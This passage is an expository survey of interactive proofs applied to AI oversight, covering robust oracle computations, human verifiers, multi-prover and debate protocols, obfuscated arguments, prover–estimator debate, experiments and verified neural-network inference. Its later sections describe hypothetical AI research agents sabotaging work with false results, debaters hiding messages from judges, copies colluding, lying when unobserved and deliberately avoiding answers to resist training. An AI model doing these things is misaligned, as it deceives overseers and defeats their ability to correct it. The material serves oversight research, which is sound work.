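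A cheating prover that knows which answer changed can run the honest prover's program and give the program the first lawyer's answer to that question. The conversation is then the same as with the first lawyer unless the verifier asks the second lawyer that question, which has a 10% chance. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim at least 90% of the time. To reduce that rate to one third, the verifier would have to ask at least 667 of the 1,000 questions.

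The cheating prover needs little more computing time than the honest one, so the theorem also applies to arguments. But the proof relies on a computation whose result changes with a single answer, and on two oracles that differ in only one place. Chen and colleagues found protocols for computations and oracles without these features.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if, for every input, its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. With 10,000 judgements and ε = 1%, any 100 answers can be wrong without affecting the result.

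The definition is stricter than it looks when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the program asks the lawyer whether clause 12 concerns liability and chooses its next 50 questions based on the answer. If that answer is false, the lawyer may then answer 50 irrelevant questions correctly. Only the first answer counts as a change, so a robust computation must reach the same result even when one false answer leads it to ask the wrong questions.

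For robust computations, an argument can combine a commitment with spot checks:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, records all 10,000 questions and answers, and fixes the list by sending the root of a hash tree.
2. Using Kilian's protocol, the prover shows that it knows a list that matches the root, and that a program given these answers would ask exactly these questions and reach the claimed result.
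3. The verifier picks random positions in the list, and the prover reveals the entries there.
4. The verifier asks the lawyer the same questions and accepts if every answer matches.

Without the second step, the prover could fill the list with harmless questions or claim a result that doesn't follow from the answers.

If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, each random check has more than a 1% chance of finding a wrong one. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 200 for an error tolerance ε of 1%. The probability that they all miss is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 500 checks, it is below 0.7%. If no more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the result is correct because the computation is robust. The lawyer therefore answers 500 questions instead of 10,000. A million judgements with the same tolerance would also need 500 checks.

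Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers of unlimited power. Such a prover could find hash collisions, so for each stage of questioning it sends a longer checksum instead of a root. The checksum is long enough that any two different lists close to the same list have different checksums. The verifier then works backwards from the last stage, checking that the questions it sampled follow from the answers at earlier stages.

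The table compares the resources their protocols require. ℓ is the number of oracle answers, n is the length of the input, D is the number of layers in the circuit, and d is the number of successive stages of questioning. The entries leave out factors that depend on the required level of security and, except in the last row, logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds | Which provers it is sound against |
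|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, one stage | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D | All |
| Robust computation, d stages | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | All |
| Robust computation, any number of stages | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | A fixed number | Those with limited computing time |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | log n | Those with limited computing time |

Unconditional soundness takes the verifier much more time when there are many judgements. With a million judgements and a tolerance of 1%, εℓ is 10,000, and the verifier's time includes a term of 10,000 × D. The verifier's time in the argument does not include this term.

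### When one question is enough

If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the computation doesn't have to be robust. Suppose the oracle squares numbers, and a program queries it on 3 and 5. The prover commits to a polynomial G that gives the queries and a polynomial F that gives the answers. Here G(z) = 2z + 1, since G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5, and F(z) should be (2z + 1)².

A prover that wants to replace 25 with 26 could use F(z) = 4z² + 5z, which equals 9 at z = 1 and 26 at z = 2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover has to reveal G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 450. The verifier asks the oracle for the square of 21, gets 441 instead of 450, and rejects. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at z = 1, so almost any random number would have revealed the error.

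The verifier's only query was about 21, a number the program never queried. The squaring oracle can answer that query, but a lawyer has no answer for clause (5, 7). Chen and colleagues suggest using the method with databases, since a standard technique turns any database into a low-degree polynomial. But as with the four-clause contract, the value of such a polynomial at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to read the whole database to compute it. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

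### One unacceptable clause

The contract review at the start of this section is not robust. If the lawyer would accept 9,999 clauses and object to one, changing a single answer changes the result. The tolerance would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and at that level the protocol saves nothing. A verifier that checks 500 random clauses has only a 5% chance of finding the bad one.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few human answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest that many tasks can be made robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

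Majority voting protects the review against a lawyer's mistakes but doesn't make it robust. Suppose five lawyers judge each clause, giving 50,000 answers, and all five object to the bad clause. The prover can get the clause approved by falsifying only three answers, or 0.006% of the total. With one lawyer per clause, it would have to falsify one answer in 10,000, or 0.01%.

Redundancy makes the review robust only if a bad clause affects many answers. The program could include many questions, each about whether a random half of the contract contains anything unacceptable. One bad clause would then change about half the answers to yes, but the lawyer would have to read 5,000 clauses to answer each question.

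Tasks that depend on an overall count are better suited to these protocols. Suppose a contract passes if the lawyer considers more than half of its 10,000 clauses clearly written. This rule isn't strictly robust, because a contract with 5,001 clear clauses fails if one answer changes. But after 500 successful checks, the verifier can be fairly sure that at most 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, so at least 4,901 clauses are clear, which is close enough for many purposes.

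The protocols also require someone to break the review into questions in advance. Two clauses may be harmless separately but create a loophole together, and 10,000 clauses form 49,995,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar protocols exist for tasks that nobody knows how to describe as a computation, and which real tasks are robust enough for the existing protocols.

### When the human makes mistakes

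An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a lawyer may not. The prover in this model can also ask the oracle all 10,000 questions itself. Asking a real lawyer all of them would save no work, so in practice an AI prover would have to predict the lawyer's answers. If wrong predictions or the lawyer's inconsistency make its record disagree with what the lawyer says on 1% of the questions, an honest prover passes 500 checks less than 0.7% of the time.

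A verifier could allow a few disagreements. Suppose it makes 2,000 checks and accepts up to eight disagreements. A prover whose record disagrees with the lawyer on 0.1% of questions would almost always pass, while one whose record disagrees on more than 1% would pass less than 0.3% of the time. But the lawyer would have to answer four times as many questions, and would probably make more mistakes towards the end.

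In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model such mistakes directly. In their protocol, the person is the verifier, and the claim is true or false whatever the person thinks. In their main example, a conference organiser reviews a schedule written by a language model. The model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, such as a speaker booked into two sessions at once.

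The organiser first writes down every requirement the schedule must meet. In each round, the organiser picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the claim. The organiser also rejects it if there isn't enough evidence after a fixed number of rounds, a limit that represents limited attention and fatigue. The organiser may ask for explanations too, but these use up rounds and don't count as evidence.

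How much evidence a passed check provides depends on both the check and the person performing it. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every incorrectly performed check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). For one round of Freivalds' check of a matrix product, q is ½, so if c is 0.99, the bound is 0.505.

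The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/0.505, or about 1.98. A reviewer who wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim waits until the evidence reaches 20, which takes five passes. If the claim is false, the evidence doesn't grow on average, because it nearly doubles with probability at most 0.505 and otherwise drops to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers and the rounds aren't independent.

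A longer review is also more likely to reject a true claim, because the model has to answer adequately and the person has to check correctly in every round. If both happen in a given round with probability 98%, a true claim has a 90% chance of passing five rounds but only a 36% chance of passing 50. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the reviewer performs the first check correctly with probability 98.5%, and that probability falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. To keep false acceptances to at most 10% and false rejections to at most 20%, the review must last between two and 11 rounds.

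Schedules have the same problem as contracts. If a schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check finds the conflict with probability 1/200. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 598 random checks to reach the 5% target, about three times the 200 needed to check every requirement once. Zhang and colleagues include a scheduling review that needs more checks than its limit allows.

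Splitting a review into small checks can help when one large check is too demanding. Zhang and colleagues compare five Freivalds checks with multiplying two matrices by hand, which takes the same total effort. The targets are at most 5% false acceptances and at least 90% true acceptances.

| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices directly | 6.2% | 93.8% |
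| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets, but this depends on how mentally demanding Zhang and colleagues assumed each task to be. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets both targets, with 3.4% and 96.6%.

In simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, one language model answered and a second acted as the verifier. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. In two further tests, a model deliberately defended wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of them. No people took part, so the simulations give no estimate of c.

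The guarantee against false claims requires c to hold whatever the model has just told the reviewer. That requirement is hard to justify for a persuasive model, which could make the reviewer's mistakes more likely in the rounds where they would help a false claim pass. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In experiments that William Saunders and colleagues reported in 2020, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

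## What is gained by questioning two provers instead of one?

Suppose the verifier is a lawyer checking whether all 10,000 clauses of a contract are acceptable. If a single prover says they are, the lawyer still has to read almost all of them to rule out one bad clause. A second prover that has found the bad clause can point to it, and the lawyer then reads only that clause. How much a second prover helps depends on what the verifier can assume about the two, such as that they cannot communicate, that at least one is honest, or that they have opposed interests.

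### Provers that cannot communicate

Police question suspects separately so that they can't adjust their stories to each other's answers. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced interactive proofs that work the same way. The provers can agree on any strategy in advance, but they can't communicate once the questions begin.

Four radio stations that all interfere with one another need four frequencies, but two provers, Alice and Bob, claim that three are enough. The verifier picks two stations at random and asks Alice for both frequencies. It then picks one of these two at random and asks Bob for its frequency. It accepts if Alice's frequencies differ and Bob's answer matches hers for that station.

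Bob doesn't know which pair Alice is discussing, so his strategy is a fixed list of one frequency per station. Some pair on that list must share a frequency, and the verifier picks that pair with probability at least 1/6. Alice then has to name two different frequencies, so she contradicts Bob's list on at least one station in the pair, and the verifier asks Bob about that station with probability at least 1/2. Each round thus exposes the lie with probability at least 1/12, and the provers pass 50 rounds with probability at most about 1.3%.

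With four stations, one prover could write out the whole list. Two provers become useful when the list is too long to send. Suppose each station's number has 100 binary digits, so there are about 10³⁰ stations, and a short program determines which pairs interfere. A single prover could make up frequencies as it went along, because the verifier would almost never ask about the same station twice. Two isolated provers can't do this without contradicting each other.

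A false list this long might contain only one clash, which random questions would miss. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund solved this problem by having the provers encode the list as a polynomial, which spreads the error out. They proved that two isolated provers can establish every claim in NEXP. More provers can't establish any claims beyond these, because a table of their answers to every possible question would be a certificate that a program could check in exponential time.

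### What entangled provers can establish

The provers might also share entangled particles. Measurements on such particles can be correlated in ways that no advance agreement can reproduce, although the provers can't use them to send a message. In one well-known game, the verifier sends each prover a random bit, and each replies with a bit. To win, they must give different replies if both received a 1 and the same reply otherwise. Without entanglement they can win at most 75% of the time, for example by always replying 0. With entanglement they can win about 85% of the time.

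Entanglement helps dishonest provers coordinate, but it also gives honest provers new abilities that the verifier can test. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that two entangled provers can establish every claim in RE, including that a program stops. The result is known as MIP* = RE.

The verifier in "MIP* = RE" makes the provers generate their own questions by measuring shared entangled particles, and tests that they do so correctly. This compresses a long game into an exponentially shorter one. To check whether a program stops, the verifier runs it for n steps and accepts if it stops. Otherwise, the verifier plays a compressed version of the same game with 2ⁿ steps in place of n. If the program eventually stops, honest provers always win. If it never stops, no finite amount of entanglement lets the provers win even half the time.

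The theorem has little practical use for checking programs. The honest provers need quantum computers and an amount of entanglement that nobody can calculate in advance. If we could calculate a limit on the entanglement from the program's text, we could decide whether the program stops by trying every strategy within that limit. The theorem has mattered more in mathematics, where it settled a problem about infinite-dimensional operators that Alain Connes posed in 1976.

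Even without entanglement, the verifier has to know that the provers are separate. A company can ensure this by running two copies of an AI model on its own disconnected machines, but a customer who reaches both copies through the supplier's website cannot be sure that they are separate.

### When at least one prover is honest

If one of the two provers is honest, the provers can communicate freely. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed a protocol called refereed delegation for this case. A verifier gives both provers the same program and accepts if their outputs agree. If they disagree, it searches for the first step where their runs differ.

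Suppose the program adds the numbers from 1 to 8. Alice reports 36 and Bob reports 37. Both start from 0, so the verifier asks each for the sum halfway through, then keeps halving the part where they first disagree.

| Step the verifier asks about | Alice's sum | Bob's sum | Where the dispute began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Steps 5 to 8 |
| 6 | 21 | 22 | Steps 5 to 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | Step 6 |

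The verifier now calculates 15 + 6 = 21 and rejects Bob's answer. Three rounds are enough for 8 steps, and 40 are enough for 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

A real program may use gigabytes of memory, so the provers send the root of a hash tree instead of the full state. Forty rounds with two 32-byte roots each come to 2,560 bytes. For the disputed step, the provers open only the few memory cells that it uses. The verifier must assume that nobody can find hash collisions, but it doesn't need polynomials. The method also works with human judgement. If the disputed step is a question to a lawyer, the verifier asks the lawyer that one question. The method can also settle disputes about running a neural network, if both provers' arithmetic matches exactly.

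The assumption that at least one prover is honest is harder to satisfy with AI models. If both provers give the same false answer, there is no dispute and the verifier accepts. Copies of one model will often make the same mistake, so using a hundred copies instead of two may not help.

### Debate and PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes giving the provers opposed interests. Two AI models argue for different answers before a human judge, and developers train each model to win. Neither model has to be honest by nature, as long as it can win by exposing the other's lies.

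The number of turns determines what such a debate can settle. A polynomial-time judge working alone can decide claims in P. If Alice may speak once, she can supply a certificate, so the judge can decide claims in NP. If Bob may then reply, the judge can decide claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y", and each further turn allows another quantifier. With polynomially many turns, debates can settle exactly the claims in PSPACE.

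Every claim in PSPACE can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers. Alice says the formula is true, and Bob says it is false. They go through the variables in order, with Alice choosing true or false for each "there is" variable and Bob choosing for each "for every" variable. The judge then fills in their choices and evaluates the formula once.

Alice can always choose values that keep a true claim true, whatever Bob chooses, and Bob can likewise keep a false claim false. For example, if the claim is that for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true, Bob chooses x and Alice wins by choosing the opposite value for y. As with a single prover, a program with polynomial memory can explore every possible conversation, so debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE.

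A single prover can establish the same claims through sum-check, but only if the verifier can evaluate a polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 5. The judge in a debate evaluates the formula only at true and false, so the formula can include questions to a lawyer, and the result relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle.

The debaters can settle whether a lawyer would answer yes to an even number of 1,024 questions, though a single prover would save the lawyer little work on this claim. Alice says whether the number of yeses is odd or even in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these statements is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about one question, which the lawyer answers. Chen and colleagues can do without the second prover only by excluding computations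 like this, where changing a single answer can change the result.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge needs to read. In its basic method, Alice writes out the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob names one he says is wrong. If the circuit has 2⁴⁰ gates, the judge reads 43 bits: 40 to identify the gate, one for its claimed value and two for its inputs. Bob loses if the gate is correct.

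Every problem that debate can settle efficiently has a protocol in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't do much better, because each bit read can lead to only one of two next positions. Across all possible runs, a judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge must read about 20 bits.

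A human judge needs more than 43 bits of text to decide whether a step in a legal argument is valid. The debaters in this model also have unlimited computing power, and the transcript may be enormous.

Alice couldn't write out the transcript of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a way round this called cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of Alice when she makes a claim, and Bob can question the copy later. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answers to it. Like the isolated Bob with his list of frequencies, the copy in effect commits Alice to a complete transcript. Bob names a step where two rows don't fit together, and the judge asks separate copies for those rows. This extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

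Barnes and Christiano introduced the method because dishonest players in their experiments with human debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. An isolated copy of the debater has to choose a meaning before it knows which one will be convenient.

### Debaters with limited computing time

These theorems assume that the honest debater can find the winning moves, however long that takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption for many problems. Its protocol applies to any computation that people could check step by step if they had enough time.

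*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear flaws, and analyse the rest. A human expert judges whether a study has a clear flaw.

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting the expert's answer wherever the instructions call for one.
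2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and asks the expert at most one question.

If the full computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps to win, no matter how much computing time the opponent uses. The number of human answers stays fixed as T grows.

Experts don't always give the same answer. In a version of the protocol that allows for this, Alice predicts the probability of each answer, and the debaters toss coins together to choose one, so neither can control the result. Bob can dispute a probability instead of a step, in which case the judge asks the expert the same question repeatedly. About 400 independent answers would usually be enough to tell a probability of 70% from one of 60%.

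The main limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. A trained model may reach its answer by shortcuts that people can't follow. If it takes a million steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another million, the full argument has a trillion steps.

The debaters can write roughly two million steps instead of a trillion, but only if Bob can tell which of Alice's steps is wrong. Alice writes down only her own million steps, Bob picks one that he disputes, and she expands that one into a million steps for people to judge.

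### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is composite, but neither can find the factors. Alice splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor.

One of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. He guesses, Alice divides the range he chose, and they continue for about 1,000 rounds. Bob almost certainly ends up at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge rules for Alice, even though both debaters knew from the start that her conclusion was false.

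Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could persuade the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. More ordinary arguments are harder to dismiss. If an argument has a million steps and one unknown flaw, and Bob guesses in each round which half contains the flaw, his chance of reaching it after 20 rounds is about one in a million.

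Rejecting every such argument would also mean rejecting many correct ones. An honest Alice may need a million steps, all correct, while a dishonest Bob says that one of them is probably wrong. A judge who checks a few steps will find them correct whichever debater is honest. The judge can tell which one is honest only by checking a large part of the argument.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying with human debaters, including ones about icebergs and a train on a circular track. To construct one, a dishonest debater starts with the answer they want to defend and looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. By repeating this, the debater collects claims that together support the answer,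 but doesn't know which of them are false.

Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Two that were less than half written out already had about 30 claims each. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

Debate can establish much less when the debaters have limited computing time. With unlimited debaters, cross-examination lets the judge check claims in NEXP, but with polynomial-time debaters, the judge can trust only claims in MA, the class of claims with a certificate that a verifier can check using random coins.

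One proposed defence in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* lets Bob challenge Alice with similar problems whose solutions he has planted. In the example of the 600-digit number, he could multiply two primes and ask her to factor the result. If she failed, the judge would have a reason to doubt her claims that certain ranges contain no factors. This defence works for only some problems.

### Prover–estimator debate

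Another defence lets Bob admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol first published in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

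Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, only one of which is false. Neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice then picks one subclaim for a person to judge. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. It is true nine times out of ten, so her average gain is zero. If all ten subclaims were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time. The scores thus distinguish an honest argument from an obfuscated one even though Bob finds no flaw in either.

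However, a dishonest Bob can also use small probabilities. He can say that exactly one of the ten true subclaims is false, without saying which. That would make the main claim certainly false, but his probability for each subclaim would be off by only 0.1. With 1,000 subclaims, it would be off by only 0.001, and Alice would gain almost nothing by correcting him.

The protocol therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in its subclaims' probabilities change its conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10.

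Arguments with plenty of independent support do better. Suppose a drug works if a majority of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Choosing the 10 at random is the least conspicuous way to do this, and it changes the probability for each of the 40 by 1/4. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are, as long as two thirds support the drug.

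The size of the rewards grows by a factor of ρ each round, so when a dishonest Bob is finally caught, Alice gains more than she lost in earlier rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least a certain minimum on average, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to about that minimum times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable, so she can't get around it by obfuscating.

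An earlier preprint defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a false answer to a particular one. The bound on Bob's computing time includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10⁵⁴ for 60. The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him using a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

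### Barnes's objection

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on a forum for alignment researchers, where Barnes replied. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. She had wanted a way to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. The stability condition excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct.

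Irving agreed with her, saying that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem and that he wanted more debates with human participants and better test questions. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views, since it shows that obfuscation threatens only the acceptance of true claims. He thought it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist. He suggested, as one test, asking whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. It isn't clear what independent evidence for the answer would look like.

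Another reader asked what happens if Alice can see a flaw that Bob can't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have similar abilities, as two copies of the same model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments Bob can't answer.

### Why delicate arguments remain expensive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol that gives stronger guarantees for the same stable arguments. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and she loses if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of her argument.

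In the drug example, if Alice claims that 40 of the 60 studies are sound and support the drug when at most 30 do, at least 10 of those 40 claims are false. Even if Bob knows nothing about the studies and picks one of the 40 claims at random, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/4. If every subclaim rests on a similar majority and the argument has six levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/4⁶, or 1 in 4,096. About 12,300 repetitions would therefore catch a lie with 95% probability, even though the complete argument has 60⁶, or about 47 billion, claims at the bottom.

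Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. But each repetition can end with a question to a person, so a debate with six levels could require 12,300 human answers, which is a lot for one claim. With two levels, about 47 repetitions would be enough.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. The number of questions must grow roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels, even when an honest Bob helps the judge. For a contract in which all 10,000 clauses must be acceptable, ρ is 10,000. Bob can save the lawyer from checking every clause by finding the bad one, but to find it he has to predict the lawyer's opinion of about 10,000 clauses.

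This makes it harder for a cleverer protocol to overcome Barnes's objection. To handle long, delicate arguments efficiently, researchers would have to use some known regularity in human judgement. They could also, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, require Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and use debate only for the rest.

### Experiments with language models

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong answer half the time. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested both on disputed factual claims about Covid-19. The human judges, some of whom were sceptical about the disease, reached about 70% accuracy with debate, which outperformed consultancy by about 10%. Language models judging with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy.

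In earlier experiments, judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models in 2024.

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, Covid-19 claims | People | About 70% | About 10% better than consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, questions about stories | People | 88% | 60% without help |
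| Khan and colleagues, questions about stories | Language models | 76% | 48% without help |
| Michael and colleagues, questions about stories | People | 84% | 74% with consultancy |

According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the judges' errors in Michael's human consultancies happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence, so this task suits debate especially well. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic questions in 2024, debate still did better than consultancy. But it consistently did better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

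Developers already use something similar to train models in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 DeepSeek project in which one model criticised a proof and a second model criticised the first one's critique.

Prover–estimator debate also needs models that estimate their own uncertainty accurately. In 2025 Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen asked ten language models how likely they were to win debates against one another. The models' average estimate was about 73% at the start and 83% by the end, although only one side can win. An estimator this overconfident would lose points to an honest prover, so training would have to correct the overconfidence.

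An accuracy of 88% is encouraging for a judge who hasn't read the story, but it is very different from a soundness error of 12%. Repeating a protocol with fresh coins reduces its soundness error, but a persuasive false argument may fool the same judge every time. These experiments also didn't train debaters to look for obfuscated arguments, so they provide little evidence about how often such arguments would succeed. Barnes wants experiments to use well-trained judges and require very high reliability, rather than a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

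### What a safety case would need

In 2025 Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument for safety rests on four claims:

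1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest once the company starts using it.
4. The company can tolerate some errors in the agent's work.

Replying to a reader who asked about biased judges, Irving separates two questions. The first is whether the result would be safe if people checked every part of the argument, allowing for small errors, and the second is whether training through debate produces that result. Theorems about debate mainly address the second, and even there they depend on the human answers being right. If people are systematically too optimistic about new safety methods, checking every part won't help. Debaters might also hide messages in their choice of subclaims, much as a prover could hide one in its choice among 1,024 acceptable schedules.

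A theorem that honesty is a winning strategy doesn't show that training will find that strategy. A model might never try the honest answers that would have won, or might deliberately avoid them to keep training from changing its behaviour. Two copies of a model might also cooperate, with one ignoring the other's lies, if training has given them a goal that matters more to them than winning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on overseeing powerful models should focus on what they can learn, not only on which answers a judge could certify.

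A model's honesty in debates doesn't show that it is honest elsewhere. It could learn to tell the truth when an opponent is ready to challenge it and still lie when it writes code that nobody will debate. The sketch therefore includes continued training after the company starts using the agent. That training can correct dishonesty only if the debates cover the kind of work in which it occurs.

A model that is mostly honest can still do serious harm. Under the conditions of the theorem on prover–estimator debate, a model trained to equilibrium answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. If ε is 0.1%, as many as 5,000 answers in a million could be wrong. The theorem doesn't limit which ones, so they could include the model's reports on whether its successor is safe.

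## Can the running and training of a neural network be proved?

A neural network is a program with fixed weights, so a provider can in principle prove that it ran a particular network. Customers have reason to want such a proof, because they can't otherwise tell whether a provider answered their prompt with the advertised model or a cheaper one. The provider has to prove that a particular set of weights gives this output on this input, which is a claim about a computation's result (claim B above). It fixes the weights beforehand by publishing a short commitment to them, such as the root of a hash tree.

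### From layers to equations

Most of a network's work is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a table X of activations, the numbers computed so far, by a table W of weights. Each entry of the result is a sum,

Y(i, j) = Σ X(i, k) × W(k, j),

so sum-check applies directly. If the sum has 5,120 terms, 13 rounds reduce a claim about Y to one claim about X and one about W. The prover uses the commitment to confirm the claim about W. As in the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol, the prover and verifier then work back layer by layer to the prompt, which the verifier knows. The verifier never reads the weights.

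Between multiplications, the network applies non-linear functions. One of the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A chip can compute this with very little work, but a polynomial needs a high degree to match it. ReLU is 0 for 129 of the 256 whole numbers from −128 to 127, so any polynomial that matches it on all 256 has degree at least 129. Provers therefore list each input with its output and show that every pair appears in a public lookup table.

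Language models also compute exponentials and square roots very often. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for a model with 32 billion parameters. To prove one run on 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), the prover commits to about 600 billion numbers and makes about 700 billion lookups.

To work quickly, Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime just below 2³¹, which gives the prover a new way to cheat. Modulo 97, for example, 100 and 3 are the same, so a prover could replace an activation of 100 with 3 and still satisfy the equations. Some sums in a language model reach about 2³⁰, so Sable includes range checks to keep both sides of every equation below the prime. Its lookup method has a similar weakness, because it counts each pair's occurrences modulo the prime. Modulo 97, a false pair that occurs 97 times counts as 0. The number of lookups far exceeds the prime, so Sable divides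 them into batches of at most 2³⁰.

### The trouble with floating-point numbers

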